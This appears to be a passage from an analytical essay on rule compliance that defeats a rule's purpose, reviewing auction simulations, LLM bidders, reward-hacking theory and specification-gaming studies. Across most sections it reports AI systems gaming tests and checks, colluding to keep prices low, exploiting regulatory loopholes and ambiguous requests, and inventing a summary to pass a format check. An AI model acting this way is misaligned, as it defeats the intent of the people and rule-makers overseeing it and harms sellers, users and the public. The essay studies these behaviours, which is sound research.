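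Late bidding depended on how much the bidders' values differed. In the main simulations, values varied by at most 0.1% around an average of one million, so a bidder that competed normally could expect almost no profit but would gain a lot if a rival's bid was lost. In two-bidder auctions with a hard close, only about 2% of bidders bid late when the range of values was half the average, compared with between 17% and 35% when it was a ninth of the average. Duffy and Ünver argue that narrow ranges are realistic for goods such as computer monitors, which have a well-known shop price.

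Late bidding became much more common when one bidder in each auction followed a fixed, naive rule. Whenever this bidder was not in the lead, it raised its bid by the smallest step that reached the current price. In auctions with one or two adaptive bidders alongside it, more than 80% of the adaptive bidders bid late under the hard close. A further experiment paired one adaptive bidder with one naive bidder. Nearly 80% of adaptive bidders bid late when a fifth of late bids got lost, and nearly 85% did when all late bids arrived, even though the two bidders met for only one auction at a time. People in the human experiments also bid late most often when every bid arrived.

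Late bidding in real auctions probably has more to do with avoiding a bidding war with a naive rival than with cooperating against the seller, because avoiding a bidding war works even if no bids are lost and the same bidders never meet again.

### What the evolved bidders could not do

Duffy and Ünver let their bidders wait until the last period to bid but did not tell them to. Some random plans included last-period bids by chance, so the algorithm only had to select them from a small set of possibilities that the researchers had defined in advance.

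The menu left out several things that the travel agents of 2000 could do. Adaptive bidders could not respond to a rival's bid during the same auction, except by deciding in advance whether to bid in the extra periods. They remembered only whether a rival had bid late, not prices from earlier auctions.

Above all, the simulated bidders could not make token bids. The smallest bid in the main simulations was a third of the bidder's value, or more than 300,000 when the minimum increment was 1. A plan also contained at most three bids before the extra periods, so no bidder could have kept an auction open alone if the auction closed after any period without bids. Duffy and Ünver also ran versions with 10 and 30 possible bid sizes, and late bidding in two-bidder auctions with a hard close stayed at about 60%. But their auctions had no inactivity rule, so bidders did not need small bids to keep them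 open.

### A language model on an imitation eBay

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. Unlike an evolved strategy, it can bid in an auction after reading a description of the rules. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o do this in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. They added many experiments in later versions, and these results come from the September 2026 version.

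Each auction had three GPT-4o bidders with private values between $0 and $99, and lasted ten periods, which the instructions called days. Each day, the bidders saw the current price and chose whether to raise their maximum bid or hold. They took turns in random order until the last day, when they decided simultaneously so that nobody could respond to a final bid. Their only goal was to maximise profit. Under the soft close, a last-day bid that changed the leader added another day.

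In 19 of 30 hard-close auctions, the winner made its decisive bid on the last scheduled day. Under the soft close, this happened in 2 of 30, and one more auction was decided on an extra day. The median time of the decisive bid moved from the last day to halfway between the fifth and sixth days. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0002).

Some of the 19 late bids may not have been sniping. Shah and colleagues recorded the last day on which the winner raised its maximum, so a winner that raised it a little every day would also count as late. This matters less for the comparison between closing rules, because gradual bidding alone would not explain why decisive bids came so much earlier under the soft close.

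It is harder to tell whether the bidders worked out the advantage of waiting or learned it from their training text. The instructions described an eBay auction in which bidders could bid "even on the final day", and GPT-4o's training text may well have included advice on sniping on eBay. It may also have included research on Amazon's extensions, so the response to the soft close doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. An unfamiliar market with an invented closing rule would be a better test.

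Language models sometimes apply familiar bidding advice in auctions where it doesn't apply. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examined the plans models wrote before bidding in sealed-bid second-price auctions. In 38% of GPT-4o's plans and 63% of those from Google's Gemini, the main idea was to bid below value to keep a profit margin. That is sensible when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction, bidding below value only risks losing the item.

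The GPT-4o bidders also could not learn from experience, since each auction stood alone. In a separate test, Shah and colleagues let GPT-4o play 15 sealed-bid auctions in a row and showed it the earlier results, but its bids came no closer to the theoretical optimum.

Shah and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, now an old model, in the eBay setting. Another of the five models in their study, GPT-5-mini, reasons at length before answering. It bid almost perfectly in sealed-bid auctions with private values, but it never completed an auction in which it had to decide at each new price whether to stay in. It stated the best strategy at the outset and did nothing further. Newer models may therefore time their bids quite differently from GPT-4o.

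### Low bids without an agreement

The two-bidder strategies that evolved under the hard close kept prices down through the timing of bids, without any communication. Language models have kept prices down more directly, by bidding low.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 bidders compete 300 times for the same kind of item. Both bidders had the same valuation of the item, and the winner paid its own bid. After each round, each bidder received the result and the bid that would have been enough to win, and wrote notes for its next turn. The bidders could not exchange messages.

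In a single auction of this type, competition should push both bids up to the item's value. If one bidder offers $7 for an item worth $10, the other can offer $7.01 and win. But when the same two bidders meet repeatedly, both can profit if neither raises the price.

The outcome depended on one sentence in the instructions. Both versions told the bidders to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. Each then added a true statement that did not mention cooperation. One reminded the bidders that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits", at least when they won, and the other that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction".

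Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value with the reminder about lower payments and 0.6% with the reminder about winning. One of the two bidders always got the item, so their combined profit came out of the seller's revenue, which was about 77% of the item's value with the first reminder and 99% with the second. Each figure comes from 12 runs.

Fish and colleagues based this experiment on *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022), which studied bidders that use Q-learning. A Q-learning bidder keeps an estimate of how much each possible bid will earn. It usually chooses the bid with the highest estimate, occasionally tries one at random, and updates its estimates from the results. These bidders also learned to keep prices low without being told to, but Q-learning takes a long time, whereas GPT-4 needed no training on the auction.

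A model might bid low only because it takes the reminder about lower payments as advice to do so, so low bids do not prove a strategy to hold prices down. Fish and colleagues have better evidence of strategic behaviour from their main experiments, in which GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. The researchers also stopped the simulation at various points and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up, which suggests that concern about retaliation contributed to the high prices. Fish and colleagues did not report a similar test for the auctions.

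In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated part of the pricing experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and again found prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. They did not repeat the auctions, so the evidence on low bids still comes from a 2023 model.

Other researchers have found limits to this kind of cooperation. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report that identical language models set prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when some models were more patient than others, and to 7% when they had access to different data. Adding more competitors also broke up the cooperation, much as extra bidders did in Duffy and Ünver's auctions. Differences in model size did not, because the models settled into leader and follower roles. *Evaluating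 LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) likewise found that groups of sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collude than those running on the same one.

Some experiments give the models instructions to cooperate, so they provide little evidence about what agents find by themselves. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the instructions set the goal of establishing "a low-bid cooperation state to save money" and explained how to signal and punish. The bidders then lowered their bids.

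Suppose the auctions in the experiment by Fish and colleagues had banned agreements between bidders, with the stated purpose of protecting price competition. The GPT-4 bidders would have complied with the wording, since they had no way to make agreements. With the reminder about lower payments, the seller would still have lost almost a quarter of the revenue that competition should have produced, and the bidders would have profited. That would meet all four conditions for purpose-defeating compliance. The experiment had no such ban, so it shows only that the behaviour is possible.

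### Has a learning agent discovered token bids?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a learning agent discovers token bids under an inactivity rule. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes close in some respects. It trained bidders by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The auctions sold several products over many rounds, under an activity rule like those used in spectrum auctions. Each product carried a number of points, and the total points of a bidder's bids could not rise from one round to the next. Training bidders under such a rule does not by itself show whether they learn to satisfy it with bids they don't mean.

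*Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) trained bidders for auctions in which staying in costs money. The 2000 travel game was nearly the opposite, because an agent could keep an auction open for about a dollar.

An agent that can discover late bidding may not discover token bids. A learner can find late bidding just by trying the same bid at different times and comparing the profits, but to find token bids it has to connect a small bid now with a profit several minutes later, in an auction that would otherwise have closed. It would often get no useful feedback, because its bid makes no difference if another agent's bid has already restarted the clock. Eight agents learning together might therefore take longer to discover the tactic than two.

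Accounts of the 2000 competition are public, so a language model that placed token bids under an inactivity rule might be copying UATrader rather than discovering the tactic itself.

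## How does training produce compliance that misses the purpose?

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and a rule lowers the reward only for behaviour that breaks its wording. If an easier way of complying earns more reward than the intended way, an agent that tries both will settle on the easier one, even if nobody planned it.

### Why a larger penalty can change nothing

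A procedural rule effectively gives a learning agent a yes-or-no test of its visible behaviour. Token bids passed the inactivity rule's test as easily as serious bids did.

In symbols, let b be a way of behaving, R(b) what it earns without the rule, and T(b) the result of the test, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the rule-maker charges a penalty λ for failing, training pushes the learner towards the behaviour with the highest value of

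R(b) − λ × (1 − T(b)).

The penalty term is zero for behaviour that passes the test. Once λ is large enough that every failing behaviour earns less reward than some passing one, the learner ends up with the highest-reward behaviour that passes. The formula doesn't include the rule's purpose, so the rule achieves its purpose only if that behaviour happens to serve it.

In a hypothetical auction, a bidding agent has three strategies, and the rule-maker wants serious early bids. Waiting until the end to bid used to earn the agent the most, so the rule-maker penalises it.

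| Strategy | Pay with no rule | Pay with a penalty of 10 | Pay with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid seriously early | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay silent until the end | 10 | 0 | −90 |
| Place a token bid early and a serious bid late | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without the rule, the learner stays silent and earns 10. With a penalty of 10 for silence, it switches to token bids and earns 9. Any penalty above 1 would cause that switch, but no penalty, even 100, would produce serious early bids, because it lowers only the payoff from silence. To change that, the rule-maker would have to reduce the payoff from token bids below the 6 that serious early bids earn, by changing what the rule tests or what a token bid costs.

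A simple model of learning shows how a rule might seem to be working to a rule-maker who looked only at the first round. Suppose the learner starts by using each strategy a third of the time. After every round, it multiplies each strategy's share by that strategy's payoff and divides by the average payoff. With a penalty of 10, the average payoff is 5 at first. Serious early bidding earns more than that, so its share rises from 33% to 40% after one round. But the token strategy's share rises to 60%, which raises the average payoff to 7.8. Serious early bidding now earns less than the average, and after ten rounds its share is under 2%.

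The learner also has to try the token strategy at some point. If it never does, it settles on serious early bids and the rule succeeds.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the designer actually uses. A policy π is a full plan for how to act in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

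J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is incomplete but safe, because no change that raises the robot's reward can leave the house dirtier overall. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot will clean the attic alone (1 point of true value) rather than the other two rooms (2 points).

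In the bidding illustration, the agent's pay is the proxy. Suppose the true reward is 1 if early bids reveal the agent's demand and 0 if they don't. Switching from serious early bids to token ones raises the pay from 6 to 9 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0. The rule-maker has dealt with agents that place no early bids, but the definition requires checking every pair of strategies, including strategies that nobody has used yet.

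That is a very demanding standard, partly because agents can mix strategies. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and proxy values of 0, 2 and 3. Both scales rank them in the same order. However, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and C averages 1.5 on each scale, which is higher than B's true value but lower than its proxy value. Switching from the coin toss to B would therefore raise the agent's average proxy value and lower its average true value.

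Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. But for any finite list of policies, there are less trivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward. A rule may therefore be safe while agents have few options and fail when they get more. For example, the bidders that Duffy and Ünver evolved had no token bids to choose from.

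The definition covers what could go wrong, however unlikely, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that almost no realistic proxy would pass. They start from why designers pick a proxy in the first place, which is that it goes together with the true goal in ordinary behaviour. When people drive normally, for instance, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Reward hacking then means that an agent which optimises such a proxy does worse, by the true reward, than the ordinary behaviour did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition in one line:

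J<sub>true</sub>(best policy for the proxy) < J<sub>true</sub>(ordinary policy).

By this standard, the token bids in the illustration may not be reward hacking. If agents placed no early bids before the rule, they revealed nothing then, and their token bids reveal nothing now, so the rule has failed without making matters worse. Purpose-defeating compliance requires only that the rule fail, so it is closer to the definition by Skalse and colleagues.

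In an auction, the proxy may also be exactly what the principal wants, because the purpose it leaves out is the rule-maker's.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent's behaviour is valid under the scoring rules. In the second, the agent gets round the task through a bug or an omission in its environment. Purpose-defeating compliance resembles the first kind, since it doesn't depend on a bug.

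### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a learner that behaves much as the formula predicts. The experiment uses a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares, with dirt on four of them and a bin on another. The robot can carry a piece of dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so both methods raise its count.

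After 500 practice rounds with only the sensor's reward and some guidance on where to move, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor. It had covered dirt twice and taken nothing to the bin.

Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt, and for still holding a piece when time ran out. Those are the only two ways to satisfy the sensor without disposing of the dirt, so in every round

sensor gain = dirt delivered + penalised acts.

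If each penalised act reduces the reward by λ, the robot's total reward is the sensor gain minus λ times the number of such acts, which equals dirt delivered + (1 − λ) × penalised acts. Osei set λ at 2, so each act of concealment lowered the total by 1. If λ had been below 1, hiding dirt would still have increased the total. The size of the penalty didn't matter in the bidding illustration, because the penalty applied to silence and not to token bids.

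The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, which was a large improvement. But it was still holding a third piece when the round ended, so the problem was not completely fixed.

The penalty was not enough on its own. Covering dirt takes one action, which a robot can easily hit on by chance, while a delivery takes a long sequence of correct moves. Osei therefore filled half of every training batch with recorded examples of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote those examples, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the untreated robot.

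In an auction, chance may work the other way, because an agent is more likely to stumble on a single serious bid than on a series of token bids followed by a late one. The result also comes from one fixed layout, and Osei could write an exact penalty only because both tricks were known. Laidlaw and colleagues say that constraints of this kind move the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints.

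### Loopholes in 72 simulated regulations

Real regulations have many more possible loopholes than a grid with a rug. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would find them through reinforcement learning. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings:

- Thirty-two are historical. The researchers took real regulations whose loopholes regulators had later closed, and removed the amendments (the "patches") that had closed them.
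- Twenty are synthetic settings with deliberately planted loopholes, such as a school system that rewards high graduation rates.
- Twenty are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, moved to places like a magical academy.

The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has freely available weights. It received the text of the regulation, its role and the scoring system. It was told to score highly but was not told to look for loopholes. In each of ten rounds it wrote six plans. Another language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, identified the actions in each plan, their consequences and the points they earned.

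A plan got no reward if it broke one of the current patches or was malformed. Otherwise it got 1 if it beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it didn't, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank among the six plans. After each round, Gemini turned the successful loophole strategies into new patches, which went into the model's instructions for the next round. The model could therefore earn the full reward only with a plan that complied with every patch and beat the best score so far.

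The researchers compared training with three ways of using the same number of plans without changing the model. The table gives the average share of the known loopholes that each method found:

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Writing all 60 plans at once, with no patches | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Evolutionary search, combining the best plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |
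| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |

In the historical settings, the trained model found the most loopholes, and 91% of its strategies matched a real loophole. But the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes just by writing 60 plans, so the model already had most of the ability before training. In the invented settings, training had no advantage over the best alternative.

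Liu and colleagues attribute this to the design of the invented settings, which concentrate on planted loopholes and leave little to discover once a model has found them. Alternatively, the model may have read about the historical cases. The two explanations are hard to separate, but memory can't account for everything, because the untrained model also did well in the invented settings. Some evidence also suggests that training taught a general skill. At its best point, a model trained only on the historical settings found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the invented settings.

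One historical setting concerns the delays US drug makers could impose on cheaper generic competitors. The first patch from the training run stopped companies from obtaining several successive 30-month delays, as a 2003 law had done. Later patches limited payments to rivals for staying off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Other patches matched proposals that Congress had still not passed in 2026.

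Not every strategy was purely compliant. In an airline setting, the model suggested booking a longer route than needed and getting off at the connection, because such tickets can be cheaper. It also advised travellers not to link their frequent-flyer accounts to these bookings. The airline could suspend accounts for breach of contract, so at least part of the plan was a way to avoid punishment for breaking a rule.

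The amendments are also weaker evidence of purpose than a statement from the original rule-makers, because regulators may have come to dislike a practice only after they wrote the rule.

### Penalties, safeguards and patches

Liu and colleagues varied the penalties in the historical settings from zero to 20 times their normal size. In a social-media setting, for example, the normal penalty for a suspended account was 100 points, so the largest was 2,000. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes found stayed roughly the same. This is what we would expect from the bidding illustration if most of the strategies avoided the penalised outcomes.

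Changes to the training method did little better. Without any defence, the model found 70% of the known loopholes in three settings. Making its plans less random reduced this to 57% at best. Keeping the model close to its original version, or periodically resetting part of it, left the figure between 67% and 73%. With only three settings, differences this small may be due to chance.

Safeguards based on refusal depended on how the researchers worded their request. The model often refused when they told it to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when they asked for a high score, even though the resulting plans also exploited loopholes. When they asked it to review the strategies it had found in training, it flagged only 37% as exploitative.

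Training in five of the historical settings was extended from 10 rounds to 100 to test whether the patches would eventually outpace the loopholes. The model kept finding new loopholes, and the number ranged from 12 in a setting about basketball salary caps to 65 in the airline setting. Each patch was another yes-or-no test with its own easy ways to pass. Many patches prohibited the visible form of a strategy but left its mechanism intact, so the model could reword the plan without changing its substance.

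The patches did make loopholes harder to find and generally less profitable, although the cycle had not ended by round 100. In four of the five settings, scores peaked early and then declined. In the last round, no plans passed in four settings, and only 17% passed in the airline setting.

### How reliable are the simulated results?

All these results depend on a language model, Gemini, which acted as the simulator, wrote the patches and judged whether a strategy matched a historical loophole. A trained model might simply have learned to produce strategies that Gemini rates highly.

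The judge's verdict matched the human one on 93 of the 100 pairs of strategies and patches that the researchers checked. This is reassuring, although the task was hard enough that the two human annotators disagreed with each other on 17 pairs. People also accepted Gemini's identification of the actions in a plan about 90% of the time. That checks only one step of the simulation, not whether the actions would have had the same consequences in the real world.

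Liu and colleagues also showed the Qwen model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the model was not exploiting how the simulator scores plans, but the evidence is weak because training can adapt a model to a quirk in the scoring that the model cannot describe when asked.

They present the experiments as evidence for a mechanism and not as a measure of real economic damage, which seems right.

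### Does reinforcement learning make gaming more common?

SocioHack measured what happened in the settings where the model trained. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning also makes models more likely to game tasks they meet later. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, they built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. They count all of these behaviours as specification gaming, but only some involve complying with a rule:

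| Setting | Gaming behaviour | Does it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones | Yes, the instructions require the link |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota | Yes, only valid sales count |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty | No, it passes a loose check on format |
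| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Writing code that passes every test, including a wrong one | No, it meets all the tests |
| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Giving a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour | No, it meets the grader's standard |
| Multiple choice between actions | Choosing a harmful action that earns a high reward | No, the model may choose either action |
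| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant | No, the choice of emails is left to the model |

The data-entry setting comes closest to a token bid. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the checking program, saw that the program tested only the summary's format, and made up a summary in that format.

The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the later model was developed from the earlier one through training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and programming problems. The later model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. OLMo 3 had the smallest increase, and its earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained this way.

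The average increase was 301% in the settings classed as coding (data entry and the two programming ones) and 43% in the others. This fits the idea that models carry over habits from training, where they solved many programming problems with automatic checks. However, some earlier models were not capable enough to get far in the data-entry task, so they couldn't have gamed it. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

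*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained with automatic checks. When asked to work out a general rule from examples, models produced answers that passed the checks without doing the intended reasoning.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two kinds of instruction. One gave the model an alternative when a task was impossible, such as skipping it. In the data-entry setting, this reduced gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which gamed 7% of the time. It worked less well in the programming settings. The other instruction prohibited the specific exploit. This almost eliminated invalid sales but had much less effect on how often models wrote code that passed an incorrect test.

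A prohibition may work best when it repeats a rule that the model would otherwise break, and less well when the model games the task by meeting a test, but two settings are too few to establish this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that people who use these models usually won't know every exploit in advance, so they couldn't write such precise prohibitions.

The comparison does not show what in the training caused the increase. Training may have rewarded similar exploits, or it may have taught the models a general style of reasoning that leads to gaming. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the leading models' training data.

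### Loopholes in ambiguous requests

When a request has more than one meaning, a model can also comply with it in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with what a user wanted. A model might be given 100 gold rings and told to keep as many as possible while complying with the user's requests. If the user asks for "some gold rings", the model can technically comply by handing over one, though the user almost certainly wants more.

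The user's position here is like the rule-maker's, and the instruction to keep the rings represents the principal's interests.

Llama-3.1-70B gave away only one item in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen 2.5 models generally gave more. Llama and Gemini gave no more when they had 10,000 items than when they had 10, or when the items were paper clips rather than sports cars. Choi and colleagues would expect people to be more willing to comply when little is at stake.

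The models had understood the request. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, all the larger models correctly answered that it was more than one item.

In another experiment, the ambiguity came from combining "and" with "or". Suppose a client pays 30% tax if they live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity, and 10% otherwise. The client is single, lives in New York and has donated. If the condition means "(lives in Texas and is married) or has donated", the client pays 30%. If it means "lives in Texas and (is married or has donated)", the client pays 10%. The researchers also swapped the two rates, so a model could do better than average only by changing its reading to suit its goal.

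Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this more than the other proprietary models, although it had not exploited the word "some". Qwen-2.5-72B did it too, but no model came close to taking every opportunity. The card-game version of the test is better evidence than the tax version, because many models thought the government would prefer people to pay less tax, and so had no reason to think the lower rate defeated anybody's purpose.

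The third experiment used 36 stories in which a boss, a colleague or a subordinate makes an ambiguous request. In one, the model is asked to put "some paper" in a printer and can choose to fill it, add a single sheet or refuse. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash again chose the loophole relatively often. Who made the request had no consistent effect on the models' choices, whereas earlier research found that it matters to people.

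Smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning generally did not exploit the loopholes, even though R1 was one of the models that gamed more after reinforcement learning. The smaller models had learned from R1's written answers, without reinforcement learning of their own, and the tasks were very different, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that reinforcement learning increases gaming.

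Choi and colleagues gave the models the conflicting goal in their instructions and did not train them on it. The results show that models from 2024 and 2025 could recognise and use a loophole, which is a necessary step, but they do not show that training would lead models to look for one.

### Meeting every limit on a program

The closest recent parallel to the token bids arose by accident. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) studied how well language models can write simple rules for making predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. For comparison, they gave the job to general-purpose coding agents. Each agent got 250 examples and had to submit a short, readable program made of if/then rules.

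The researchers wanted the agents to develop the rules themselves by studying the examples and trying out ideas. They tried to ensure this by barring the submitted program from importing other software, looking up training examples or containing learned numerical weights. They did not restrict what an agent could do in other files.

OpenAI's Sol found the gap in 10 of its 24 runs. It downloaded a standard machine-learning package, used it in a separate script to find good rules, and copied those rules into the program by hand. In one run on loan data, it fitted a decision tree, which splits the examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, and rewrote the questions as if/then rules in a program that met every restriction.

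Sol benefited from the shortcut. In those 10 runs, its error rate was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the best other system on the same task. In its other 14 runs, it was 1.0 point higher. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 installed the package in three runs each, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in two, but all three did worse than the best other system.

Kumar and colleagues then repeated Sol's 24 runs with an explicit ban on using or writing a learning algorithm. They found no sign of the shortcut in any run, and Sol's average error on the seven main datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The clear instruction apparently worked, unlike in the programming tests of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. One reason may be that the original instructions had never said that the shortcut was unwelcome.

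This case meets most of the test for purpose-defeating compliance. The programs followed the wording, the intended experiment did not take place, and the shortcut was an easier way to get good rules. The evidence of a recorded purpose is weaker, because the original instructions expressed the purpose only through the restrictions, and the researchers spelled it out after seeing what the agents did. The limits also applied to the finished program, while the purpose concerned how the agent produced it. The inactivity rule had a similar gap, since it counted bids but was meant to encourage serious bidding.

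The study doesn't show whether Sol's training caused the behaviour. An experienced programmer might well have used the same method without meaning to get around a rule.

### Behaviour that nobody chose

People designed the token bids of 2000 and could explain them. By contrast, Osei chose the sensor's reward but never told the robot to use the rug to hide dirt, and Liu and colleagues did not tell their model to exploit drug patents. Similarly, a developer might train a bidding agent by rewarding it for profit and not know that it places token bids until somebody examines the bidding record.

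Without a designer's account, it is harder to show that an agent complies in a certain way *because* that way demands less of it. The agent's own explanation may help. For example, Llama-3.1-70B wrote that giving one pencil would satisfy a request for "some" while letting it keep as many as possible. But Choi and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model actually reached its answer. Kumar and colleagues found the shortcut in the logs of what the agents had downloaded. They could not have detected it from the submitted programs, which looked like ordinary rules.

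One advantage of studying trained agents is that investigators can retrain or rerun them with one thing changed. If an agent stops making token bids when they become expensive and resumes when they become cheap, it very probably makes them because they are cheap.

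## Is such behaviour misconduct or a fault in the rule?

The answer depends partly on whom the agent works for and partly on who is harmed when the rule fails. In the 2000 travel game, the agents served their developers, the harm was limited to a tournament, and the organisers blamed their own rule. In real markets the public may be harmed, so regulators have also tried to hold bidders responsible. Experience in Australia's electricity market suggests that this is difficult when a case depends on what a bidder was thinking.

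### Whose purpose is defeated?

The token bids of 2000 defeated the rule-maker's purpose but not that of the agents' principals. Osei's cleaning robot, by contrast, failed its own principal when it hid dirt under a rug, because the person who had set its reward was also the one who wanted the dirt in the bin.

The failure has much the same cause in both cases. The agent could pass a test more easily than the test's author intended. Changing what the test measures is one remedy for both.

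Blame is harder to justify for a bidding program than for a trained model that games its task. A developer can reasonably call the model's behaviour a defect, even if a careless reward caused it. A program that places token bids is not defective from its developer's point of view, because it is doing its job.

A principal can inspect a trained agent, retrain it or switch it off, but a rule-maker usually can't do any of that to a bidder's software and has to change the rules or punish the bidder. A bidder that gives up a profitable tactic may also lose business to rivals that keep using it, an excuse that doesn't apply to the cleaning robot.

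Making agents more loyal to their principals would therefore not protect rule-makers. A perfectly loyal bidding agent might exploit a closing rule more thoroughly than a careless one. We also cannot infer from token bids whether a trained model will cheat its own developer.

Sometimes the same act works against both the regulator and the agent's principal. Suppose a power company tells its bidding agent to maximise profit within the law, and the agent finds a tactic that makes money but leads to a fine. The agent has frustrated the regulator and also ignored the company's instruction to stay within the law.

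### Blaming the rule

Market designers tend to see compliance that defeats a rule's purpose as a predictable response to incentives. Wellman and colleagues, for example, called the inactivity rule ineffective and did not accuse the token bidders of cheating.

The best argument for treating such behaviour as a fault in the rule is that the rule-maker is best placed to prevent it. The rule-maker chooses the rules and can test them beforehand and change them afterwards, while bidders are supposed to compete. In *Australian Energy Regulator v Stanwell Corporation Limited* (2011), a case about electricity bidding, Justice Dowsett of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that "self-interest is the essence of competition". The judgment also quotes the argument that, in fairness, people who must obey a law are entitled to rely on the ordinary meaning of its words.

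The main objection to treating such behaviour as a fault in the rule is that other people may be harmed before the rule is repaired. A bad tournament rule leads to a few chaotic games, but a bad electricity rule can raise bills for years. A repair can also do harm if it blocks useful behaviour that looks the same as the harmful kind. And a badly written rule doesn't automatically excuse the people who exploit it, since they and the rule-maker can both be at fault.

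### Holding bidders to good faith

Regulators often add a general standard of conduct to the specific rules. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER, 2014) argued that every electricity market design prohibits some behaviour that harms the market's efficient operation.

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules that the AER enforces, compared several such standards in *National Electricity Amendment (Bidding in Good Faith) Rule 2015* (2015). Authorities in Alberta, Canada, may act against a generator whose primary purpose is to stop competitors from responding to its offers. The European Union prohibits energy trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. New Zealand requires "a high standard of trading conduct" without defining the phrase.

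A general standard can cover tactics that nobody predicted, and a bidder cannot satisfy it just by placing a bid of the right form at the right time. But the regulator often has to show why the bidder acted, and an honest bid can look exactly like a manipulative one. Bidders may also avoid useful conduct because they don't know what the standard prohibits.

New Zealand tried to reduce this uncertainty with three "safe harbour" conditions. A generator automatically meets the standard if it offers all its available capacity, revises its offers promptly when it receives new information, and does not raise prices or profit from higher ones when demand cannot be met without it. The conditions give generators more certainty, but a generator can satisfy any such checklist on paper without serving its purpose.

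### Respecting evident purpose

A third view is that agents should respect a rule's purpose whenever it is clear, even if the wording allows something else. Employers already expect this of their staff. Rule-makers would not have to close every gap, and regulators would not have to prove intent. Agents may be able to recognise the purpose, since the larger language models that Choi and colleagues tested could say what a user wanted even when they exploited the wording of the request.

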